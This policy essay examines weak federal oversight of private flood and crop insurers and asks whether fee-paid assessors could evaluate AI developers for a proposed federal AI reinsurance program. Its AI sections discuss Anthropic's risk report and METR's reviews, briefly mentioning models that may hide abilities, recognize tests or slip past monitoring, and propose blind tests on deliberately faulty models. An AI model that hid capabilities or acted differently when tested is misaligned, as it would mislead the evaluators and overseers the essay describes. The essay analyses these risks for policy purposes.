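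Inspectors used their judgment to choose which claims to reinspect, considering things like the size and complexity of the loss. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but it can't show how common they are. If FEMA had drawn 1,000 claims at random and found errors in 50, it could have estimated that between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent of all the claims had errors. FEMA also reinspected a company's claims only if the company had more than 400 from one flood, which left out almost $1.5 billion of the $16.5 billion in claims for fiscal 2005 and 2006.

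FEMA replied that reinspections were never meant to be a definitive audit and that it already selected claims at random. GAO disagreed that the selection was random. In June 2012, FEMA adopted procedures for random selection that also covered companies with fewer claims. By February 2013, according to GAO's follow-up, more than 90 percent of companies had submitted their required audits, and a similar share had undergone a claims review within three years.

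### What was in the claim files

GAO also examined 177 claims that companies had paid in fiscal 2005 through 2007. The adjuster's preliminary report was missing from 36 files, and the final report was missing from 36. Many other reports were late. In all, 125 files, or 71 percent, failed at least one test. GAO was more likely to select larger claims, so the 71 percent is not an estimate of the share of all claims with problems.

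Without the adjuster's final report, a reviewer has little chance of finding out whether the company paid the right amount, though a missing or late report does not mean that the payment was wrong. FEMA also pointed to the exceptional number and complexity of the claims. The files from FEMA's own review of Hurricane Sandy claims later turned out to be incomplete too.

FEMA's monthly data checks could not make up for poor files. A contractor compared each company's summary accounts with the transaction records that the same company had submitted. If a company had paid $60,000 for a $50,000 loss and recorded $60,000 in both places, the figures would have matched despite the overpayment.

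GAO recommended testing a sample of transactions against the underlying records. FEMA disagreed, saying the transactions were "audited at the source", although few companies had completed their audits in the years in question. FEMA later satisfied the recommendation by collecting the audits. Its own bookkeeping was also poor. In fiscal 2006, its finance staff had to correct more than 100 accounting entries totaling about $260 billion, many times what the program paid in claims.

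These problems are older than the WYO program. GAO's *Weaknesses in the Financial Controls of the National Flood Insurance Program* (1977) warned that the insurers' pool could not produce accurate or timely financial data. *The Financial Control over the National Flood Insurance Program* (1977) reported that HUD's inspector general had concluded that neither the pool nor the federal office overseeing it had the technical staff to manage an automated system.

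### Supervising the companies' vendors

Many WYO companies have a vendor keep their flood accounts, so the accountants often audited the vendor instead. GAO found in 2007 that 39 of the 40 company audits for fiscal 2001–2002 came from one accounting firm's review of one vendor. Over the next two audit periods, reviews of two vendors accounted for 58 of the 72 company audits, including all 35 for fiscal 2003–2004.

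This saves money, and one visit can uncover a fault that affects dozens of companies. The accountants who reviewed the vendor for the 39 companies found that it had inadequate controls over its financial reporting, and that its accounting staff and executives lacked the expertise to catch errors. The vendor rejected the recommendation to adopt formal procedures, and FEMA did not follow up because the vendor soon went out of business. FEMA could still have asked whether the 39 companies had noticed the problem, and how they had been checking the firm that kept their accounts.

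FEMA also used a contractor for much of its supervision. In 2009, about 68 FEMA employees and between 105 and 110 contractor employees managed the flood program and oversaw about 90 companies. An independent adjuster could inspect a house for a vendor, which reported to an insurer, which reported to FEMA's contractor. A mistake might reach a federal employee only as part of a total for thousands of claims.

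Since fiscal 2026, FEMA has required each company that uses vendors to submit a vendor oversight plan. The plan must list the work each vendor does and describe how the company will make sure the vendor follows federal rules.

The requirement doesn't cover independent adjusters, and it may not cover engineering firms like those in the Sandy disputes, which could count as "contractors" rather than "vendors". The company is responsible for their work, but it doesn't have to explain in its plan how it checks that work. The plan also describes the checks a company intends to make, not the results. FEMA would learn more from each vendor's error rate, especially where several companies use the same vendor.

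### Quality reviews of crop claims

RMA depended even more on the companies to check themselves. In 2004 it had 78 compliance employees in six field offices, for a program that paid claims on 330,000 policies. Companies had to do quality reviews of all claims of $100,000 or more and of claims RMA had identified as suspicious.

For its 2005 audit, GAO read the files for 120 claims that RMA's data had flagged. These were the 100 largest flagged claims and 20 others that represented different kinds of suspicious pattern. Companies should have reviewed 80 of the 120 but had reviewed only 59, and most of those reviews were just paperwork checks, such as verifying the arithmetic. The sample was not random, so the results may not apply to ordinary claims, but a careful company would have started with large, suspicious claims like these.

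RMA had known about the problem for years. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general recommended a reliable review system in 1993 and reported in 2002 that RMA was no closer to having one. RMA had not decided what counted as an error or how many errors were too many. In 2009, according to GAO, RMA began requiring companies to report their review results and began testing their quality control systems.

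A company might pay a claim it doubts to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. In 2007, GAO told Congress about an insurer that paid a farmer more than $500,000 even though it thought the farmer filed frequent, questionable claims. The company expected the farmer to fight a refusal, and RMA would not specifically reimburse its legal costs. If the policy was in the Assigned Risk Fund, the company would have had to keep only 15 to 25 percent of the loss, or roughly $75,000 to $125,000, and the loss-sharing bands would have reduced that further. A long lawsuit could easily cost more. A WYO company has the opposite incentive, because the government pays most of its legal bills when it refuses a claim.

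Estimates of incorrect crop insurance payments are hard to compare over time because they cover different problems. In 2005, RMA put incorrect payments at about 5 percent of claims but acknowledged that it had not tested its method. The department estimated $62 million in incorrect or poorly documented payments for 2006. For 2008, GAO cites $431 million in losses from fraud and abuse, about 5 percent of that year's $8.6 billion in claims.

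### Finding suspicious farmers in the data

In 2001, RMA began using data mining, a computer search for unusual patterns, to choose which farms to inspect. It looked for farmers with much higher losses than their neighbors, farmers who repeatedly claimed that bad weather had prevented planting, and groups of farmers, agents and adjusters whose records suggested collusion. The searches flagged about 3,000 farmers a year.

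Some farmers seemed to be reporting crops from one field as if they had grown on another. A farmer who insures each field separately can report most of the harvest on one field and claim a loss on the others, then report the good harvest on a different field the next year. The table shows three of a west Texas cotton grower's fields. The grower had insured about 700 pounds an acre, and the payments shown are for all the grower's insured fields.

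| Cotton reported, pounds per acre | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field 101 | 1,419 | 113 | 184 |
| Field 102 | 156 | 1,769 | 366 |
| Field 103 | 208 | 230 | 1,523 |
| Insurance payments | $539,233 | $450,077 | $639,457 |

Bad weather would be unlikely to spare a different field each year. But to prove that the grower had misreported the harvest, adjusters would have needed to appraise all the fields just before picking.

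RMA sent its list to the Farm Service Agency, another part of the department, which has offices in farming counties. RMA requested 11,966 inspections from 2001 through 2004, and the agency carried out 64 percent of them. In nine states it carried out no inspections in at least one of those years, and its headquarters didn't know until GAO pointed this out.

The inspectors mostly blamed a lack of time. Some also doubted that RMA or the insurers would use their findings, and RMA had not told the inspectors why each farmer was considered suspicious. In one Ohio case, an inspector saw a healthy soybean crop just before the 2003 harvest. The farmer's insurer did not receive the inspection reports until after the harvest, too late to measure the crop and test the farmer's claim.

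In 2006, RMA began explaining its suspicions to inspectors and sending the list twice a year, in time for both fall and spring planting. The Farm Service Agency still refused to commit to doing every inspection. It said in 2005 that it didn't have the resources, and GAO found its position unchanged in 2009.

RMA reported that data mining and the inspections saved $312 million from 2001 through 2004, mostly in claims that it estimated farmers would otherwise have made. The figure for 2002 was $112 million, which equals the drop in payments to farmers on the inspection list, from $234 million in 2001 to $122 million in 2002. RMA therefore seems to have counted the whole drop as a saving.

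That probably overstates the effect. RMA chose many of these farmers because their recent claims were unusually high, and some of those claims would have fallen the next year without any inspection. Better weather, though, is an unlikely explanation, because 2002 was a poor year for crop insurance, the only one from 1997 through 2006 in which the companies had an underwriting loss. RMA also said that some farmers on the list bought less insurance and a few gave it up. The program probably saved money, but RMA would have needed to leave a random group of flagged farmers off the list to learn how much.

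### Why penalties are rare

From 2001 through 2004, RMA used its data to flag roughly 12,000 cases and imposed 114 penalties, such as fines and bans from the program. Many of the farmers in those cases had probably done nothing wrong. Still, RMA's staff requested 235 penalties, about twice as many as the agency imposed.

In 2000, Congress gave RMA broader powers to punish farmers, agents, adjusters and insurers that deliberately broke program rules. RMA officials said they could make little use of these powers without regulations defining a violation. They sent drafts to the department's lawyers in 2001 and 2003 but did not get approval. The department told GAO that it could impose penalties without the regulations, although it agreed they would help. RMA issued them in December 2008.

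Criminal cases were rare too. RMA's referrals to the inspector general fell from 37 in 2000 to 14 in 2004. After 2000, federal prosecutors declined more crop insurance cases than they accepted. They said the cases were complicated, required many documents and often involved less money than other crimes.

RMA also did not pursue money it might have recovered. GAO calculated that RMA could reclaim up to $74 million from the 21,310 farm businesses that in 2003 failed to report at least one owner with a stake of 10 percent or more. The true amount may have been lower, because in 5,848 cases the tax numbers in two government databases differed by only one digit, which could have been a typing error. The Farm Service Agency began sharing its ownership data in 2006, but RMA never acted on the recommendation to recover the money.

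Slow rulemaking and the difficulty of proving intent seem to explain the shortage of penalties in the crop program better than RMA's dependence on insurers does, since most of the cases involved farmers. In the flood program, dependence on the companies is a better explanation. FEMA officials told GAO in 2007 that they had not used their legal power to demand detailed cost records, for fear that companies would leave. FEMA would then respond more slowly to disasters, and homeowners would have more trouble finding an agent.

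The crop program gives some reason to doubt this fear. It began requiring detailed expense reports in 1994, and private companies continued to deliver the insurance. But crop insurers can also earn underwriting gains, so they may be more willing to put up with paperwork than WYO companies.

Expelling a company is harder than asking for its records. FEMA would have to move the company's policies, which might number in the hundreds of thousands for a large company, while customers were still making payments and filing claims. A threat to expel a company over a few missing reports is therefore not very believable. Shared vendors could make it more believable, because another company using the same vendor might be able to take over the policies without moving the records to a new system.

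### Warning signs

A reviewer can look for several signs that supervision is failing or that someone may be exploiting the program. None of them proves fraud, but all of them appeared in the two programs:

- The agency can't produce its own audits. FEMA could give GAO only two of the companies' audit reports until it asked the companies and their vendors for more.
- Basic information is missing. More than half of the flood premium records that FEMA's contractor extracted for GAO had missing or incomplete names, addresses or policy dates. The contractor blamed programming errors in the extraction.
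- Checklists replace inspections. When RMA examined 17 crop insurers in 2002, they relied so heavily on check sheets that it could not confirm they had done the required reviews.
- The person handling a policy benefits from it. GAO found 24 crop insurance agents who had sold policies to farms they partly owned without reporting it. One adjuster worked on a claim that paid $91,094 to a farm in which he had a one-third stake.
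- Businesses keep disappearing. An RMA study found that farm businesses that bought insurance for only a year or two had higher claims than long-term customers. Officials in two states said some owners dissolved their businesses and started again under new names, which hid their claims history.
- Unusual policies skip the automatic checks. RMA's regional offices wrote special terms for some farms, and its computer system did not test these policies for errors. One farmer's total premium was $1,555 for about $520,000 of cover. The correct premium was $155,473, so somebody had probably put the decimal point in the wrong place.

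## Whether hired insurers would assess AI developers carefully

The federal government could promise to pay for catastrophes caused by AI developers and hire private insurers or reinsurers to judge which developers to cover, at what price and on what conditions. These companies would earn a fee for this work and lose nothing if a developer they had approved caused a disaster. WYO companies work on similar financial terms, but FEMA gives them a manual for these decisions, and nobody has written one for AI.

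### Stetler's three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a three-tier federal program. Developers of the most capable models would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb losses that recur but are not catastrophic. Federal reinsurance would cover rare, extreme losses.

Stetler cites nuclear power, terrorism insurance, crop insurance, "flood reinsurance" and medical malpractice as precedents, and draws a mainly financial lesson from them. In the abstract of the published version, Stetler writes that federal reinsurance "enabled markets to function despite underlying volatility", and lists agriculture among the examples but not flood. Stetler also expects the tiers to turn safety practices into standards that insurers can use, and to let the government oversee developers through eligibility rules instead of licenses.

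Crop insurance supports the financial lesson, since private insurers kept selling policies after the 2012 drought, when the government bore most of the underwriting loss. It offers much less support for the idea that insurers will set safety standards, because crop insurers apply rules that the government writes.

Flood insurance is an awkward precedent even for the financial lesson, because the government passes some of its own flood risk to the private sector, according to the Congressional Budget Office report excerpted by InsuranceNewsNet. Stetler proposes the reverse, with the government reinsuring private insurers.

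Stetler's first tier would put private money at risk, so the assessors would bear some losses. But an insurer could lose no more than its policy limit, and the worst losses would far exceed that limit. If insurers sold little or none of this cover, the government would have to rely on assessors with almost nothing at stake.

### Why a developer is not like a house or a farm

| | Flood and crops | AI developers |
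|---|---|---|
| Number insured | about 7 million policies | a handful of companies |
| Basis for the price | a federal formula | expert judgment |
| What the assessor checks | elevations, foundations, harvest records | what a model can do, and whether the safeguards work |
| Claims | thousands in most years | possibly no catastrophic claim for decades |

With millions of policies, an agency can draw a random sample of a company's files and estimate its error rate. An AI program would have too few developers for that. It would also learn very little from losses. Suppose it covered five developers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance of ten years without one would be:

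0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

If careless assessors missed problems that doubled the risk to 2 percent, the chance of ten years without a disaster would still be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the assessors had done their job.

The risk of insuring an AI developer also changes faster than the risk of insuring a house. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, says that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and warns that risk models based on past losses cannot keep up. At that rate of doubling, agents at the end of a one-year policy could complete tasks about eight times as long as at the start. The developer's safeguards might have changed too, for better or worse.

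In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use six tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Losses should be accidental, measurable, independent of each other and limited in size. The premium should be acceptable to both sides, and the cover should not encourage deliberate or reckless harm. Leung and colleagues consider a failure in a widely used AI model the clearest new problem for insurers, because it could produce claims from many customers at once. Floods and droughts also fail the independence test, which is one reason the government is involved in insuring against them. But a drought usually leaves much of the country unaffected, whereas thousands of businesses in every state may use the same AI model.

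### What one assessment takes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The argument that the risk is low rests on eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behavior in tests less reassuring. An assessor has to judge arguments like these, and a standard application form would be of little help.

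METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an insurer with only the public report would have had too favorable a view of that monitoring.

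Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much more access for its next review, which dealt with the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different risks, comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's view.

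According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence. A federal program would need to see such evidence to check an assessor's work, even if the public could not.

Anthropic has also let six METR staff work inside the company. It announced on October 15, shortly before the first of these reviews came out, that they were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace (reported in Japanese by 春夏冬, 2026, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The same staffing at five developers would take 30 specialists. If each cost $500,000 a year, the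 total would be $15 million, which is small beside the losses a federal program might cover. Finding 30 qualified people who did not already work for a developer would probably be harder than paying them.

### The case for assessors who earn only a fee

METR's reviews are good evidence that people can examine a developer critically even when they would not have to pay for its disasters. They do not show that a company would do the same for a fee, because METR is funded by donations. METR does still depend on the AI companies it has worked with, which have given it access and free use of their models.

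A federal assessor could be harder for a developer to shut out than METR is. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If the government made access a condition of cover, a developer that shut out the assessor would lose its insurance. This would be a strong threat if the law, investors or customers required developers to be insured. Otherwise, a rich developer that didn't want the cover could ignore it.

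The assessor could also be a firm of specialists that only assesses AI developers. Such a firm could lose all its business if it recklessly approved a developer, while a large insurer might survive an embarrassing mistake in a small AI department. The specialist firm would therefore have a reason to protect its reputation even without capital at risk.

Two papers propose private checkers of this kind. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies authorized by the government certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI systems. In both proposals, someone other than the inspector would bear the loss.

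When electricity was new, property insurers paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). The insurers, not the inspectors, had to pay when certified equipment caused a fire, so they had a reason to notice if the certificates were worthless. A federal agency that hired assessors would need to check their work itself, and FEMA and RMA have often done this kind of checking poorly.

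### The case against

Reputation encourages care most when mistakes come to light. If a contractor's roofs leak, customers find out the next time it rains, but an insurer assessing AI developers could be careless for ten years without a catastrophe, as in the example above. It might then have a good reputation because it was lucky or because developers found it easy to work with.

The assessor would also have very few clients. If it had five developers of equal size and they could switch to another firm, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. The government could weaken the resulting pressure to please developers by choosing and paying the assessor itself. Personal ties would be harder to avoid, because the people who understand these models tend to know each other. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and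 argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

Paying the assessor a share of premiums could make the problem worse. Suppose the government copied the flood program and let the assessor keep 30 percent of each premium. The assessor would earn $15 million for covering a developer with a $50 million premium and nothing for refusing. It would earn another $3 million if it raised the premium to $60 million. A WYO company can't raise its income that way, because FEMA sets the price of the policy. An AI assessor with more freedom over prices would have reasons to exaggerate a developer's risk and to approve the developer anyway.

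Insurers may not yet have the skill to assess AI developers either. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey cited by *Underwriting the Agent Economy* thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Those businesses were not necessarily the underwriters' customers, and most presumably used AI rather than developed it. The gap still suggests that some underwriters are too easily satisfied.

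### When insurers reduce harm, according to Trout

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the fullest account of when insurance makes an industry safer. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would benefit if more developers bought insurance. Trout completed the research before joining and says the company did not fund it. The company's interest is still relevant because the article recommends requiring some developers to buy insurance.

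Trout asks when an insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates. That depends partly on how badly the customer would have behaved without insurance. Trout thinks AI developers have poor incentives to prevent catastrophes because they are racing for market share, they could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, and rivals would share the benefit of their safety research. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry's.

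There is therefore a lot for an insurer to correct, but whether it does so depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. Large commercial customers get more attention than households, because one inspection can prevent a large loss. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention. Insurers also prepare more carefully for catastrophes than for small, frequent losses, because they can't rely on adjusting prices after claims come in. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic leaks and spills, but to have done little about routine pollution, or even made it worse.

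Trout finds that specialist insurers and mutuals have the best records. A mutual is owned by its customers, who benefit directly when it prevents losses. These customers also know their own industry and can pressure careless members. Trout considers national compensation funds the worst arrangement. One example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a reckless one. A federal AI program that charged every developer the same rate would have this flaw even if its assessors were excellent, unless an unfavorable assessment had some other consequence.

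Competition can discourage insurers from researching safety because their advice is easy to copy. If an insurer spends $5 million finding out how to make a developer safer, a competitor can offer that developer a lower price the next year without paying for the research. An insurer that covers the whole industry keeps more of the benefit. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that insurers would share more safety guidance if cover was mandatory and competition was limited. But because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers everyone may prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Trout therefore favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was negligent.

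Trout therefore recommends requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance, for catastrophes only, with limits of about $2 billion or more. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million, and wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, or else require insurers to cover them jointly.

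The evidence for mutuals is mostly case studies, and the industries that formed mutuals may already have been unusually willing to cooperate. AI developers might not be as willing. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, and in a mutual those competitors would own part of the insurer inspecting Anthropic. The mutual would need strict rules about who could see what, which would weaken the peer pressure that is supposed to make it work.

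A program that paid assessors only a fee could still follow some of Trout's recommendations, such as hiring one or two specialist firms instead of 47 general insurers and giving them regular access to every developer. But Trout expects insurers to invest in models and inspections when they have a lot of their own money at risk, and a fee alone would not give the firms that motive.

### Cyber insurers had money at stake

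Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that this motive is enough. They cite cyber insurance, where insurers pay claims from their own capital but have often failed to improve their customers' security. In an article quoted by Trout, they argue that the price of liability insurance will probably give AI companies little reason to make their systems safer.

An insurer can reduce its claims without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. Suppose a $200,000 security improvement and $50,000 of legal work would each save the insurer $300,000 in expected claims. The insurer gains more from the legal work, but the customer remains just as easy to attack and may never learn what went wrong.

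A fee-paid assessor wouldn't pay the claims, so it would generally gain nothing from hiding a developer's negligence, though it might want to hide its own mistakes. In this respect, a company with no capital at risk could be more useful to the government than an insurer with a lot at risk.

Poor information is another reason. For years, cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature without developing the means of verification that would have let underwriters curb risk as well as price it. The think tank FDD (2025), in a memo supporting federal cyber reinsurance, says that underwriting has "marginally improved" security practices and that insurers still can't price the risk accurately.

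Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, so the total price must be about right even if individual prices are not.

The scanning is a serious answer to the criticism, but the profits are not, because an insurer can make money by limiting its cover, excluding the worst attacks and charging according to a customer's size and industry. A company that doubled its spending on security would then pay the same premium as before. Trout accepts that insurers lose an important tool when they price this way, but argues that premiums would still rise as a developer expanded, and so would slow a reckless race. That may be true, but these premiums would slow careful developers just as much.

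### Nuclear insurers inspect the plants

Nuclear power is the best example for those who want insurers to have capital at risk. American Nuclear Insurers is a pool whose member companies pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from an accident. It covers only the nuclear industry, and the nuclear engineers on its staff regularly inspect power plants. They give each plant a safety rating that affects its premium, so an operator can save money by fixing the problems they find. The WYO companies have no comparable system for inspecting and rating houses.

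Nuclear insurers also turned out to be roughly right about one difficult risk, even though they had very little data. According to Trout, by the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years.

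Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit. But federal regulators also inspected the plants, and an operator could lose a very expensive reactor in an accident, so the decline doesn't show how much the insurers contributed.

The comparison with AI is also limited because a reactor stays in one place and its design changes slowly. The insurers' estimate concerned serious incidents, which happened often enough for people to check it within a few years. It could take much longer to check an estimate of how often an AI developer will cause a catastrophe. Even in the nuclear pool, members' losses are capped at the top of the first layer, so they have little financial reason to distinguish a very bad accident from a far worse one.

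### Tests that could settle some of the disagreements

Before hiring any assessors, the government could test whether they need capital at risk to work carefully. It could ask developers to build models with hidden faults, mix them with ordinary models, and have several firms look for the faults without knowing which models were faulty. Some developers already have experience with this, and Anthropic's risk report uses its work on deliberately flawed training as evidence. Half the firms would get a flat fee, and the other half would lose money for each fault they missed. If each group examined 50 faulty models, and the flat-fee group found 60 percent of the faults while the other group found 80 percent, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

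Such a test would measure skill and effort over a few weeks, but it would not show whether an assessor stays strict after ten years with the same client or would notice a danger that nobody had thought to include in the test.

Insurers' records could help settle the argument over whether cyber insurers improve their customers' security. When an insurer introduces a new security requirement, customers whose policies renew in January have to meet it six months before those whose policies renew in July. If the requirement works, the January group should suffer fewer successful attacks during those six months. Researchers could make the same comparison for continuous scanning. A clear drop in successful attacks would support Trout's view that insurers have learned to improve security, while no drop would make Schwarcz and Wolff's case much stronger.

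For AI, smaller incidents would provide faster feedback than catastrophes. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the system for reporting aviation safety problems. With a few years of reports, the government could check whether developers that assessors had rated as safer had fewer incidents relative to how much their models were used. It would have to count near misses consistently, because otherwise developers that reported them more honestly would appear less safe.

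Even good incident data might not show how likely a catastrophe is. A developer could have few small failures and still be exposed to a rare, very large one. Two competent assessors could study the same evidence and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and the government would have to set a price before anyone knew which was right.

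## Contract terms for a federal AI reinsurance program

A federal reinsurer needs private policies to reinsure, and few insurers sell any to AI developers. As of late 2026, ordinary insurers are excluding AI risks from their standard policies, and specialists offer only small amounts of AI cover.

### The market in late 2026

In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published six forms that exclude claims involving generative AI. Insurers began filing the forms with state regulators a month later. By July 31, 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. CSIS puts the number of insurers at more than 60, far fewer than the number of records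 because one insurer can file in dozens of states.

Some AI exclusions are very broad. Under the broadest standard form, a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

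State regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a news report that they approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", gives an approval rate of just over 41 percent but a rejection rate below 1 percent, so its figures probably include many undecided filings. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

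Insurers are adding AI exclusions before many claims have arrived. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion.

Some companies are selling new cover instead. In September, Beazley added cover for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems and for regulatory penalties, according to Recamara's *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents.

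These products are mostly for companies that use AI, and CSIS found that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Among developers, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is a fifth of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds.

### Two proposals for a layered backstop

CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report on AI insurance, recommend a backstop modeled on American nuclear insurance. For a nuclear accident, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the plant operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

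CSIS describes an AI version with roughly $500 million of private money at the bottom and an industry pool in the low tens of billions above it, and credits this sketch to the July report. But that report calls the proportions in its diagram illustrative, and the $500 million and $13 billion it discusses are the nuclear figures. It does estimate that private markets could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions, with some strain. Neither proposal calculates how large the layers should be for AI.

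Both proposals give similar reasons for requiring private money to cover losses before federal money does. Insurers and developers that pay first have a financial reason to prevent losses, and insurers can help with pricing and claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts this arrangement with the federal terrorism insurance program, which it calls a straight subsidy that may have made insurers less careful. It also argues that the government should set conditions and collect contributions in advance, because it would probably rescue victims and vital industries after an AI disaster anyway.

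CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now, starting with a database of AI incidents, because a program designed without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". It also wants the law to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. A vague law could lead to a lawsuit like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who spent years disputing whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with roughly $1.4 billion at stake.

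Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the CSIS paper and developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, which is one of the paper's four main recommendations. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive also praised the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, and called for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Someone from Fathom also contributed to the July report, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. The paper and the report are therefore not entirely independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

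### What Congress is considering

No bill in Congress appears to include AI reinsurance. CSIS discusses the main House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, at length, but names no bill that would create the backstop it recommends. The provisions listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* include voluntary model testing and disclosure of layoffs caused by AI, but not reinsurance. The FRONTIER Act is a later version of the Great American AI Act. This could change, because another bipartisan group released an outline of an AI safety bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

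Congress is also renewing the terrorism program, and the Senate passed its version on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The program now covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism, so it presumably would not cover an accident caused by an AI model.

Congress seems closer to creating AI assessors than AI reinsurance. The June draft would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and every six months after that, and to show it unredacted material. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would look for a lenient verifier, as companies selling securities shopped among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, and that bills in two states bar their staff from owning shares in the companies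 they check. These rules would help, but a strict verifier could still lose clients.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. An assessor earns a flat $15 million a year for examining the developers in a federal program. A cursory examination takes six specialists at $500,000 each, or $3 million. A careful one takes 24 specialists and costs $12 million, or $9 million more.

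If the work is cursory, the developers have a 1.0 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. Careful work finds problems that the developers then fix, which lowers the chance to 0.7 percent. The expected saving is:

(1.0% − 0.7%) × $20 billion = $60 million a year

The careful work is worth paying for, because it saves $60 million and costs $9 million. But the assessor gets none of the saving. Its profit is $12 million for cursory work and $3 million for careful work.

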